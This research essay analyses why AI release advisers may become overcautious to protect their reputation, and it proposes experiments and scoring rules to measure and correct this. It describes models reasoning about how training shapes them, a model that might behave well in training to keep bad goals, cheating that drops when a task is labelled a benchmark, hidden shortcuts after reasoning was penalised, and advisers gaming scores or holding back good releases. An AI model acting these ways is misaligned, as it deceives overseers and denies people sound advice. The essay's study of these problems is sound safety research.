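A model could have a career concern without seeing any record if it expected its present answer to influence how developers train it. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, describe such reasoning in a recent Chinese model. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and noticed this reasoning while reading transcripts of standard tests.

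GLM-5.3 occasionally considered that developers might train a model on its output, and that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. It also sometimes considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in future situations when deciding what to do. Nobody had tried to elicit this reasoning, and the tests where it occurred did not mention training or future models. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that it developed during reinforcement learning, from the model's reasoning about what a test measured and what would score well.

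The transcripts support only one of the assumptions that the cutoff models need, that the adviser considers what will happen after the present decision. GLM-5.3 considered which behaviour training would strengthen, but it seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers shared, whereas an adviser with a career concern wants to look competent.

These two motives can lead to different advice. Suppose the best cutoff is 0.8 and a model is 0.85 confident that a release would succeed. It might say "hold" to avoid a visible failure if it cared mainly about its reputation. But if it wanted training to preserve its good judgement, it would have a reason to say "release", because that is the right answer, which it would want training to reinforce.

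Højmark and Newman worry more about models with bad goals. Such a model could behave well during training to keep its goals from being changed, then pursue them afterward.

A model that tries to please its developers could also be wrong about what they reward. OpenAI gives the example of a test in which a model should refuse dangerous instructions. The model may correctly recognise that it is being tested but conclude that always following instructions will score well. A reviewer that wanted its developers' approval could make a similar mistake and recommend releases they would rather hold back.

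The post *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* reports that models sometimes change their behaviour because of how it will affect later checkpoints, and in some cases describe those checkpoints as future versions of themselves. An AI adviser that identified with its successors would still have a reason to protect its reputation shortly before its developer replaced it.

The post also distinguishes between knowing about a consequence and giving it weight when acting. A model might be able to explain how a failed release would damage people's trust in the model, and still recommend the release without taking that damage into account. Asking a model what it expects to happen is therefore a poor substitute for observing what it recommends.

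One small experiment suggests that a recent model changes its behaviour when it learns that it is being measured. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Anthropic's Fable models worked on a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Some prompts began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With this line, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7 per cent of runs, compared with 34 per cent without it. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. These figures come from a single task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

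An adviser can have career concerns only if it takes observers into account, and Fable 5.2 seems able to do this. But it had read in the line that someone was measuring its conduct, and it is easy to infer that observers disapprove of cheating. A reviewer choosing between "release" and "hold" can't tell as easily which answer will look bad, since people may blame it for a failed release or for a delay.

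## An experiment to tell reputational caution from honest self-doubt

An adviser who doesn't care about her reputation should still take her track record into account, because it is evidence of how often she is right. In Lashkery and Lukyanov's model, the adviser is as unsure of her ability as the public is, so news that changes the public's opinion of her also changes her own. A researcher who gives a language model a good or bad record therefore changes both observers' opinion of its ability and how far it should trust its own judgement.

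Suppose half of all new AI models are safe to release, and an adviser has favourable evidence about one of them. Her evidence is right 80 per cent of the time if she has high ability and 60 per cent if she has low ability. At a reputation of 0.9, her confidence that the model is safe is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.78. At a reputation of 0.2, it is 0.64. If the best cutoff is 0.7 and she uses it, she says "release" at the higher reputation and "hold" at the lower one. Honest self-doubt therefore makes her more cautious when her reputation is lower, which is the opposite of claim (b), that caution grows with reputation.

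The two effects can cancel out. With the same success rates and no success bonus, the cutoff in Lukyanov and Vlasova's model is also 0.78 at a reputation of 0.9 and 0.64 at 0.2. The adviser's honest confidence matches the cutoff because both equal the success rate that observers expect, so an adviser subject to both effects would be undecided at either reputation. A researcher who only counted how often she said "release" could find no difference between the two reputations and wrongly conclude that her record had no effect.

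Self-doubt can raise confidence in a release as well as lower it. When the evidence is unfavourable, an adviser with a reputation of 0.9 has a confidence of 0.22, while one with a reputation of 0.2 has a confidence of 0.36, because a weaker adviser has less reason to believe bad news too. A poor record moves confidence towards the starting probability of 0.5 whether the evidence is favourable or unfavourable, whereas career concerns move the cutoff.

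### Measuring the cutoff apart from confidence

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, provide most of the method. They gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 1,000 multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it assigned to its chosen answer, adjusted to match its accuracy on other questions. They then asked the questions again with an option to decline. Based on a logistic curve fitted to the results, GPT-4o declined half the time at a confidence of about 0.77. The change was gradual, with 0.1 more confidence making it about 12 percentage points less likely to decline. The prompt included the advice that it was "better to be safe than sorry", so another prompt might give a different cutoff.

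In a second model, Gemma 3 27B, the researchers strengthened or weakened the internal signals of confidence. About 67 per cent of the effect on how often the model declined came through changes in its confidence, and 26 per cent through changes in how it turned confidence into a choice. Researchers could divide the effect of a track record in the same way, because self-doubt changes a model's confidence, while career concerns change how it turns that confidence into a choice.

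Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, come closest to adding a track record. They offered models nine programming contracts in a row, each paying $1 for a correct program and costing $1 for a wrong one. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined, with its earlier contracts and results still in the conversation. The researchers used all 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so the track records were largely a matter of chance, although every success and failure in them was real.

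Over time, several models accepted far fewer contracts, though their stated confidence fell only a little. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion, since a small fall in confidence can put many contracts below a high cutoff. But most models were less risk-averse, and so had a lower cutoff, once they had lost more than $2 overall. A poor record went with bolder choices at the same confidence, as claim (b) predicts. However, chasing losses would produce the same pattern, and the models had no observers to impress. The prompt also described past failures as a sign of overconfidence and told the models to be more judicious, so their caution may partly reflect that instruction.

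### The design

An experiment on release advice could combine these methods as follows.

1. Researchers prepare files on AI models that are known to be safe or unsafe, such as older models or ones with planted flaws. The evidence in each file is fixed, and across the files it ranges from clearly bad to clearly good. Every prompt gives the organisation's payoffs: a good release gains 3 and a bad one loses 7, so the best cutoff is 0.7.
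2. They randomly assign the adviser a good, mixed or poor record, or none.
3. They separately randomise whether the people judging the advice also have the record, and whether the outcome will affect the adviser's future use. Where it will not, the prompt promises a fixed number of further cases whatever happens.
4. In a separate conversation with the same file and record, but no mention of observers or future use, they ask for the probability that a release would succeed.
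5. They ask for a recommendation, "release" or "hold", under the conditions assigned in step 3.
6. For each condition, they fit a curve relating recommendations to confidence. The cutoff is the confidence at which half the recommendations are "release".

The payoffs in step 1 give the adviser a direct stake, if it accepts the organisation's aims. In Lukyanov and Vlasova's model, stronger career concerns don't change the cutoff when the adviser has no such stake, so the promise about future use might have no effect even on an adviser that cared about its reputation. When the adviser has a stake, the cutoff is a weighted average of the best cutoff and the one that reputation alone would produce. The prompt should also state that the organisation follows every recommendation, because an AI adviser might otherwise assume that people follow respected advisers more often.

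The records need enough detail to determine an adviser's reputation. Suppose we state in the prompt that half of all advisers succeed with 80 per cent of the releases they recommend and the other half with 60 per cent. Bayes' rule then gives the following values.

| Record | Reputation | Honest confidence, favourable evidence | Honest confidence, unfavourable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor: 12 successes in 20 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
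| Mixed: 14 in 20 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Good: 16 in 20 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Long and good: 40 in 50 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Researchers can compare the model's actual confidence with these values. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) made a similar comparison. It told one model how accurate another model's advice was, then compared the first model's change in confidence with the ideal change. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) has a prompt that researchers could adapt to present past performance. The prompt lists a model's earlier answers, marked right or wrong, and asks for the probability that the present answer is right.

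Observers' beliefs are harder to control. In their laboratory study with people, Meloso and colleagues set each adviser's ability by randomly choosing an urn that gave either informative or useless signals. Neither the adviser nor the evaluator knew which urn it was. In some sessions, the evaluator was a computer programmed to treat every report as truthful, so the researchers knew exactly how it would judge. Researchers could similarly tell a language model in its prompt that a program will update the model's rating by Bayes' rule.

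Step 4 leaves out observers because a model trying to look competent might also adjust the confidence it reports to them. Step 4 comes before the recommendation because models tend to favour their own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models assign more confidence to an answer presented as their own than to one presented as the user's.

Researchers also have to decide how to measure confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model's stated confidence, the probabilities it assigns to pieces of text, and behaviour such as hedging are not interchangeable. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that even which measure is better can depend on how one compares them. It would be safest to estimate the cutoff with both stated confidence and text probabilities. Stated confidence is often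 too high, as *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) notes, and this could make an ordinary cutoff look excessively cautious. Researchers can use the known answers in step 1 to correct the scale.

Random error in measured confidence can also make the cutoff appear to differ between records when it doesn't. Suppose the true cutoff is 0.7 for everyone, average confidence is 0.78 with a good record and 0.64 with a poor one, and a fifth of the variance in measured confidence is noise. If confidence and noise are both normally distributed, the fitted cutoffs will be about 0.68 for the good record and 0.715 for the poor one. An error in this direction could hide a real rise in the cutoff with reputation. Asking for confidence several times and averaging the answers reduces the error.

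### What each explanation predicts

The table treats each explanation as if it acted alone.

| Explanation | Effect of a better record on confidence | Cutoff when observers have the record and the outcome affects future use | Cutoff in the other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest self-doubt | Raises it for favourable evidence, lowers it for unfavourable | The best cutoff for every record | The best cutoff for every record |
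| Career concerns, rising cutoff | None | Higher for better records | The same for every record |
| Career concerns, hump-shaped cutoff | None | Highest at a middling reputation, lower for the long good record | The same for every record |
| General caution | None | Too high, equally for every record | Too high by the same amount |

A model could have both self-doubt and career concerns, and then both its confidence and its cutoff would change. If the cutoff varied with the record even when observers did not have the record, the more likely causes would be loss-chasing or imitation of cautious experts.

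The long good record helps distinguish the two career-concern patterns. It has the same success rate as the shorter good record, so honest confidence hardly changes between them. The cutoff would be higher for the long record if it rises with reputation throughout, and lower if it is hump-shaped.

Testing claim (a), that career concerns make advice too cautious, requires a different comparison. Researchers would hold the record fixed and check whether the cutoff rises above the best cutoff when the outcome affects the AI system's future use.

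### How many answers the experiment needs

Suppose researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, using a test with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. If all answers are independent, the number needed in each condition is about

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two release rates. Telling 50 per cent from 45 per cent takes about 1,560 answers per condition, and telling 50 from 40 takes about 390.

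The real effect may well be closer to 5 percentage points than to 10. In the earlier example of a hump-shaped cutoff, the cutoffs at reputations of 0.5 and 0.99 differed by about 0.05. If a model's choices changed as gradually with confidence as GPT-4o's did, that difference would change the release rate near the cutoff by about 6 points.

Testing claim (b) properly takes even more answers, because researchers have to show that the record has a larger effect when observers have it than when they do not. Detecting a 5-point difference between the two effects takes about 3,140 answers per condition across four conditions, and detecting a 10-point difference takes about 785 per condition.

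Using the same release files in every condition reduces the number needed. If a model's answers to the same file under two conditions have a correlation of 0.7, about 470 files are enough to tell 50 per cent from 45 per cent, compared with 1,560 per condition if each condition uses different files. Averaging several answers to each file also reduces the number needed. Wang (2025) calculates in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that, on a test of 164 programming problems, the smallest statistically significant difference between two models falls from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4 when researchers compare the models problem by problem and average several answers to each.

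However, repeated answers can't replace a varied set of files. In an example from Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, collecting four answers per question halves the variance, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. Several versions of one file also provide less information than the same number of unrelated files. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for this grouping made the standard error three times as large.

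*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles related questions by resampling whole questions instead of their individual paraphrases. It also compares two samples from the same model, where any apparent effect must be a false alarm. The release experiment would need to check that it can detect real effects as well. If raising the stated loss from a bad release doesn't raise the cutoff, the method is probably too weak for us to conclude much from finding no effect of reputation.

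### Wording, roles and recognition

Changing almost anything in a prompt can change a model's answer. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) found that changing a patient's gender in medical questions altered 14.9 per cent of a model's answers and rewording a sentence altered 14.1 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Researchers should therefore compare the effect of a record with the effect of rewording the same prompt, and test whether the answers move in the predicted direction instead of counting every change.

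The same instructions may work for one model and fail for another. When Kumaran and colleagues told models to decline below a given confidence, the wording that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma. They generated 20 paraphrases and chose the one that worked best. For the release experiment, it would be better to choose the wording using separate files, before anyone knows which version favours claim (b).

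A model can also use a record to infer facts that the prompt does not state. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes a study in which a model told that a product's price was higher also assumed that competitors' prices had changed. Similarly, a model might take a distinguished record to mean that the cases are easier or the company is more careful. If the prompt states all these facts, however, the model can give them too much weight.

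*The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) discusses one remedy, unblinding, which means telling the model what the experiment varies. Unblinding could also remove the confound here. The prompt would explain that the record was drawn at random and contains no information about the adviser, but that the observers believe it is genuine. Career concerns would still give the model a reason to respond to the record, but self-doubt would not. However, the prompt reveals that this is an experiment, and an honest model might want to correct the observers before giving advice.

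Researchers should address the model as an AI system in the main experiment and as a human expert only in a separate comparison. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B took less risk than people in a foraging game, but it took more risk than people when the researchers gave it a human persona. If a record changed the cutoff only when the model played a human expert, imitation would be the most likely explanation.

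Professional roles also have their own rules. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (Wang, 2026) tested nine current models that prepared estimates for a human auditor. The auditor's boss or client then disputed the estimates without new evidence. Some messages hinted at a promotion or a job for the auditor, while others had a neutral sentence of similar length instead. The models gave way in 52 of 1,484 trials with the career hint and 194 of 1,484 with the neutral sentence. When the client was the one disputing the estimate, the models referred the matter to a senior colleague in 611 of 742 trials with the hint, compared with 40 with the neutral sentence.

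The career at stake was the auditor's, so the result doesn't show whether models care about their own future use. But it suggests that a model may become careful because it treats a career incentive as a sign of improper pressure. The release experiment should therefore include a version that replaces the sentence about future use with a neutral one, and should record any attempt to refer the decision to someone else.

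Recent models may also recognise that they are in an experiment. Fable 5.2 cheated much less when a line in the prompt identified its task as a benchmark. A model that doubted the story about future use might ignore it, and researchers could then mistake disbelief for a lack of career concerns. To check for this, they could place the files among ordinary review work and later ask the model, in a separate conversation, whether the prompt looked like a test. They could also say in some prompts that the task is a test. If reputation had an effect only in those prompts, that would be weak evidence about ordinary advice.

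### A record in the prompt and a record built up in training

The experiment tests whether a trained model responds to information about its standing. It can't explain why the model has the same underlying cutoff in every condition. If a developer had stopped using versions that failed, training might have made the model too cautious regardless of its record. This would count as general caution in the experiment, even though the developer's rule about which versions to keep using had caused it. Removing the record from the prompt would not remove the caution, and instructions might not either, as with the risk-averse model that Ouyang and colleagues trained.

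Researchers could train three copies of one small model on the same release cases, each under a different rule. The first copy would be scored on each case separately. The second would lose all further cases after a failure but would not see its record. The third would see its record in the prompt, receive more cases as the record improved, and lose all further cases after any failure. To maximize its total score, the third copy would have to raise its cutoff as its reputation improved.

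The researchers would then run the prompt experiment on all three copies. The copy scored case by case should have the best cutoff, and the copy without access to its record should have a higher, fixed one. If the third copy's cutoff did not rise with its record, either the training had failed to teach the pattern or the experiment could not detect it. The researchers could tell which by scoring the copy on new cases under the training rule, because a copy that had learned the pattern would score higher than it could with any fixed cutoff.

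## Ways to reward advice on uncertain releases

If an adviser holds back too many good projects, the organisation can change what she gains or loses from each outcome. Economists have found that the cheapest way for an employer to do this is to pay the adviser after a failure. A developer doesn't need to minimise the reward it gives an AI adviser, so the harder problem is finding a score that leads the AI to give both the right recommendation and an accurate statement of its confidence.

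### Paying after a failure

Suppose an employer wants an adviser to use the cutoff c, but at that confidence her career concerns make her prefer "hold". Let D now stand for the incentive that is still missing, meaning how much better off she would be by holding. The employer can supply it in two ways:

- a success bonus of D/c, which at confidence c she expects to receive with probability c;
- failure protection of D/(1 − c), which she expects to receive with probability 1 − c.

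At the cutoff, the bonus and failure protection are each worth D to the adviser. But the employer has to make the same promise for every risky recommendation, and most of these rest on stronger evidence than one at the cutoff. Her average confidence when she recommends the risky option, m, is therefore higher than c. The bonus costs the employer an average of mD/c per recommendation, which is more than D, while failure protection costs (1 − m)D/(1 − c), which is less than D.

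With a cutoff of 0.9 and an average confidence of 0.95, the bonus costs 1.06D and failure protection costs 0.5D. Most of the bonus goes to releases that the adviser would have recommended anyway. Lukyanov and colleagues prove, without assuming that the adviser dislikes risk, that failure protection alone is the cheapest combination of payments. In their numerical example, it costs 39 per cent less than a success bonus. They also note that the cost advantage was already known. In Meunier and Ponssard's model of green subsidies, paying support only after failure avoids subsidising projects that would have gone ahead without it.

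Paying an adviser after a failure doesn't encourage her to recommend bad projects, as long as a success is better for her than a hold. At the cutoff, her prospects after a success and after a failure average out to the value of a hold. So if a success is better for her than a hold, a failure must be worse, even with the payment.

An employer can also protect the adviser without cash, by guaranteeing her job for a period or by judging her on whether the decision was reasonable given the evidence she had. If rules or office politics limit such protection, the cheapest plan uses as much as they allow and makes up the rest with a bonus for success. A firm that forbids protection altogether may find it too expensive to correct the adviser's cutoff, so two firms with identical advisers can end up with different cutoffs.

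The right amount of protection also depends on the adviser's reputation. In the numerical example, the best cutoff is 0.5. Lowering an adviser's cutoff to this level takes protection of 0.040 if her reputation is 0.5, 0.023 if it is 0.9 and 0.003 if it is 0.99, on a scale where raising her reputation from 0 to 1 is worth 1. An employer who promised every adviser 0.040 would lower the most respected adviser's cutoff to about 0.476, making her too bold.

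Even with the cheapest payment, the employer leaves some caution in place, because removing the last of it would cost more than the lost projects are worth. In the example, the employer lowers the cutoff from 0.525 to 0.508. The payments don't affect stated confidence, because this adviser says only "release" or "hold".

### Confidential review

A reviewer who stops bad projects before launch can replace some of these payments, particularly if outsiders do not hear about the vetoes. At the employer's chosen cutoff of 0.508, the shortfall in the adviser's incentive disappears once the reviewer catches about 5 per cent of bad projects if vetoes are confidential, or about 7 per cent if they are public. Public vetoes still help because they spare the adviser her share of the loss from a bad project.

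A reviewer who catches more than this makes the adviser bolder than the employer's target, and confidentiality then makes the problem worse. But the target should also fall when there is a reviewer. If a good release gains 1 and a bad one loses 9, a reviewer who stops half of the bad ones halves the expected loss from recommending a bad release. The best cutoff then falls from 0.9 to 4.5/5.5, or about 0.82.

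An AI adviser that responds only to its training reward is influenced by how the developer scores a veto, not by what outsiders hear. If a vetoed release scores zero, like a hold, training pushes the model towards a cutoff of 0.82, which is right only while the reviewer stays in place. If the developer instead deducts the full 9 points, the cutoff stays at 0.9. Vetoes are valuable to a developer because they identify bad recommendations before anyone is harmed. Review by itself gives the model no reason to state its confidence more accurately.

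### When reward costs nothing

For a developer, a success bonus and failure protection cost the same. The reward in the earlier example gives 1 point for a successful release and deducts 30 for a failed one, although the true loss from failure is 9. At a confidence of 0.9, recommending release earns an expected 0.9 − 3 = −2.1 points. It would break even if the deduction matched the true loss, so the missing incentive is 2.1 points.

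Failure protection of 2.1/0.1 = 21 points reduces the deduction for failure from 30 to 9. A success bonus of 2.1/0.9 = 2.33 points instead raises the reward for success from 1 to 3.33. In both cases, a failure counts nine times as much as a success, so the cutoff is 0.9. The second set of scores is the first multiplied by 3.33, and an algorithm that divides scores by their spread removes this difference in scale.

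The developer can also ask the adviser to state its confidence along with its verdict. The developer can then apply its own cutoff, change it when the stakes change, and combine the adviser's view with other evidence. For this, the developer needs a scoring rule that rewards accurate statements of confidence.

### A plausible score that fails

A common choice is the quadratic score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. Let q be the adviser's stated confidence, and let y be 1 after a success and 0 after a failure. The score is −(y − q)². If the adviser's true confidence is p, its average score is

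−p(1 − p) − (p − q)²,

which is highest when q equals p. A weather forecaster, who cannot influence the weather, does best by being honest.

A release adviser does influence what happens. Suppose the company releases a model whenever the adviser's stated confidence q is at least 0.9, and evaluates the advice only after releases, because a hold has no outcome to check. A hold then scores 0, while a release scores at most −p(1 − p) on average, which is negative unless the adviser is certain. The adviser does better by always stating low confidence, so that the company always holds.

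Adding 1 to the score of every release causes the opposite error. An adviser whose confidence is below 0.9 can get a release by stating 0.9. Even if it is sure the release will fail, it earns 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, more than the 0 for a hold.

A constant between 0 and 1 solves the problem. The table gives the highest average score the adviser can earn from a release, compared with 0 for a hold.

| True confidence | Confidence it must state | Nothing added | 1 added | 0.09 added |
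|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.90 | −0.41 | 0.59 | −0.32 |
| 0.85 | 0.90 | −0.13 | 0.87 | −0.04 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

The right constant for a cutoff c is c(1 − c), which is 0.09 when c is 0.9. The method works for any cutoff of at least one half. With a cutoff of 0.9, the adviser seeks a release only when its confidence is above 0.9, and it then does best to state that confidence accurately. When its confidence is lower, stating any figure below 0.9 leads to a hold and earns 0, so the adviser has no reason to be precise.

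### Giving the adviser a share

The constant works because it gives the adviser the same ratio of gain to loss as the organisation. At a stated confidence of 0.9, the adviser earns 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.08 if the release succeeds and 0.09 − 0.81 = −0.72 if it fails, so the loss is nine times the gain.

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider an organisation that always follows its adviser's recommendation and then scores the adviser on the result. They prove that the score must work like a share in the project to ensure that the adviser recommends the best option. If the organisation also wants to learn how good that option is, it can offer the adviser further shares at rising prices. The number the adviser buys shows what it thinks a share is worth.

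The corrected quadratic score fits this description. If one share pays 1 after a successful release and −9 after a failed one, an adviser that states a 0.90 probability of success holds 0.08 shares. An adviser that states 0.95 holds 0.09 shares and pays 0.0025 for the additional 0.01. The price rises to 0.5 per share for the last fraction it buys, which equals the expected value of a share at that confidence (0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5).

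Such a score can reward honesty only about the expected value of the recommended option. This is enough if a release has only two possible outcomes, because the expected value then determines the probability of success. With more outcomes, releases with different risks can have the same expected value. Suppose a success gains 1, an ordinary failure loses 9 and a catastrophe loses 999. A release with a 5 per cent chance of ordinary failure and one with a 0.05 per cent chance of catastrophe both have an expected value of 0.5. A developer cannot reward the adviser for telling these two apart without also giving it a reason to recommend whichever option is easiest to predict.

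Oesterheld and Conitzer give an extreme case of that bias. The best option could lead to any of several equally likely outcomes, while another option is certain to turn out badly. An adviser scored on forecast accuracy recommends the bad option because it can predict that option's outcome perfectly.

The developer also has to decide which outcomes to ask about. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) uses the example of a company choosing between its old software and an update. Treating "meets the target" and "exceeds the target" as one outcome would not change the company's choice, but treating minor and major failures as one would. The company sees only the result of the option it chooses, so it may never find out that it asked the wrong question.

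With several advisers, the scheme must also ensure that none of them profits when the project fails. If an AI critic earned points whenever a release it had warned about went wrong, it would gain from the company ignoring its warning. Failure protection meets this requirement because it makes up for only part of what the adviser loses.

Giving the adviser a share in the outcome puts the cutoff where the organisation wants it and makes the adviser's stated confidence accurate for the releases it recommends. It does not make stated confidence more accurate for the releases the adviser holds back.

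### Randomised decisions

In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed that no scoring rule can guarantee honest forecasts about every option if the organisation always chooses the option that looks best.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the problem with a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy. The company rewards each adviser for improving on the previous forecast, but only for the option it then chooses. The current forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind two-fifths. A new adviser agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a one-third chance.

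If she says so, the company chooses wind, and she earns 0 because she hasn't improved the wind forecast. If she instead claims that wind is hopeless, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and she earns an average of 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

Chen and colleagues show that a company can get honest forecasts about every option if it gives each option some chance of being chosen and divides the adviser's score by the probability of the option it chose. The score for an option that had a 1 in 100 chance is then multiplied by 100. On average, the adviser earns the same as if the company had tried every option, so it gains nothing by steering the choice. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will prepare for every question if any of them might be marked and those less likely to be marked carry more weight.

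Releasing some held models at random would show whether the adviser's doubts about them were justified. Otherwise, the company sees outcomes only for the models it chooses to release. But it would sometimes have to release a model it believed was unsafe. Suppose it overrides one "hold" in 100 at random, and held models have a 50 per cent chance of being safe. Out of 1,000 holds, it releases ten models, and about five fail. At 1 point for a success and −9 for a failure, the expected total is −40 points.

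A smaller probability leads to fewer accidents but makes the score less reliable. At 1 in 10,000, the company would almost never see an outcome, and a single one would count 10,000 times. The probability also has to be above zero for every model, including one that might help somebody build a biological weapon. A responsible company couldn't accept such a rule for a full release, but it might accept one for a reversible step, such as a short trial among a few employees.

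Where a company can tolerate making some release decisions at random, doing so gives the adviser a reason to state its confidence accurately, both above and below the cutoff. The company sets the cutoff itself and follows it except in the randomly decided cases.

Competition between advisers may achieve something similar without random releases. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) shows that advisers lose the motive to steer the decision when they compete in a zero-sum contest. In a simple version, each of two advisers earns its own score minus the other's. If they have the same information and both report it honestly, each earns zero whatever the company decides, so neither benefits from steering the company toward a more predictable option.

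The company can then choose its own cutoff, and the advisers have no reason to misstate their confidence to influence that choice. But two copies of the same language model will often make the same mistake. They would then earn zero against each other, and the contest would not correct the mistake.

### Cases with known answers

Test cases with known answers, such as older models and ones with planted flaws, let the developer apply the plain quadratic score to every answer, whether or not the adviser would have released the model. The adviser then does best by stating its true confidence at every level, and the developer can apply the best cutoff afterwards. This method needs no penalty for failed releases, which could make the adviser too cautious if badly chosen.

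Known answers also help when a human adviser prefers one of the decisions. Craig Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) presents a payment scheme that compensates an expert when her honest forecast leads to a decision she likes less. Chen and colleagues point out that the event she predicts must not depend on the decision. A planted flaw meets this condition because it exists whether or not the company would have released the model.

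An adviser can still learn to report the wrong confidence if its test cases contain an unrealistic mix of safe and unsafe models. Suppose half of the test models are flawed and the adviser's evidence is right 80 per cent of the time. After favourable evidence, the probability that a model is safe is 0.8. If 95 per cent of real candidates are safe, the same evidence raises that probability to about 0.987. An adviser that still reported 0.8 for real candidates would recommend holding models that should be released, and it would look too cautious even though its cutoff was right. The developer can prevent this by stating in each prompt what share of models are safe and varying that share during training.

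Past releases have a different bias because they include only models that somebody once thought safe enough to release. The adviser may also have read about the results during its training. Planted flaws include only kinds the developer thought of.

The most serious limit is that rare harms take many cases to rule out. To show with 95 per cent confidence that more than 90 per cent of an adviser's recommended releases are safe, a developer needs 29 cases with known outcomes in a row without a failure. To show a safe share above 99 per cent at the same confidence, it needs 299, and for 99.9 per cent it needs 2,995. No company has that many past releases, and thousands of variations on a few planted flaws would not provide the same evidence.

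The quadratic score also gives too weak an incentive for accuracy when confidence is close to 1. If an adviser's true confidence is 0.999, stating 0.99 lowers its average score by only 0.00008. Yet if a failure is 500 times as bad as a success is good, the best cutoff for release is 0.998, so the understatement would hold back a worthwhile release. A logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, gives a stronger incentive because the same error lowers the average by about 0.007. But the adviser still needs thousands of relevant cases to learn the difference between 0.99 and 0.999.

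Known cases are therefore the best way to train accurate confidence about common and familiar failures, and they let the organisation set the cutoff. But they provide little evidence about whether a stated confidence of 0.999 is accurate.

### A separate reward for honesty

A developer could also keep the main score unchanged and train the model to report honestly on its own advice. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes such a method, which the company developed in 2025. After its main answer, the model writes a confession about how well it followed its instructions. The developer scores the main answer on many qualities but the confession only on honesty. Admitting to a violation raises the reward for the confession without lowering the reward for the main answer.

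OpenAI compares this to an anonymous tip line where wrongdoers can report themselves, collect a reward and keep what they gained. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 this way, and in 11 of 12 evaluations the model confessed at least half the time when it had misbehaved. A later method trains a model to call a reporting tool when it secretly misbehaves. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) found that the method cut the rate of undetected successful attacks by GPT-4.1 from 56 to 6 per cent.

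Confessions, like failure protection, promise not to hold something against the adviser, but only failure protection changes the recommendation. A model trained with too large a penalty would still recommend "hold" at a confidence of 0.95, because the confession doesn't change its main score. In the confession, it might then report that it had judged the release likely to succeed but applied a stricter cutoff than the company's stated one. The developer could use this report to correct the penalty.

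A confession about confidence is harder to score than one about misbehaviour. The record of a model's actions often contains evidence that it broke a rule, but nothing there proves that its real confidence was 0.95, and after a "hold" there is no outcome to compare that confidence with. The developer would have to train such confessions on known cases and hope that the model also confessed honestly in others.

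The company must also not use a confession to make the decision it describes. If the company based releases on confessions and scored the confessions against the results, the model could again influence which of its statements were scored. Confessions would then serve as advice and have all the problems of the quadratic score.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

A developer who reads an adviser's written reasoning might find a sentence such as "a failed release would make me look incompetent". An accident at Google suggests that penalising such sentences would hide the motive without changing the behaviour.

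Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent during training, but features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

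In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty was the cause, though only two runs were compared. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

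Penalizing a release adviser for expressing worry or doubt could leave its cutoff unchanged. Its reasoning would then no longer show why it said "hold", and its stated confidence might become less accurate, since a model can avoid the penalty by sounding surer than its evidence allows. A developer who wants a lower cutoff should change the points for successful and failed releases and leave the reasoning unpenalized, so that it can provide evidence of whether the change worked.

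### Keeping the adviser away from its own marks

All of these scores require someone to judge how the release turned out. If the judge is another language model that has read the advice, a persuasive adviser may influence its own score.

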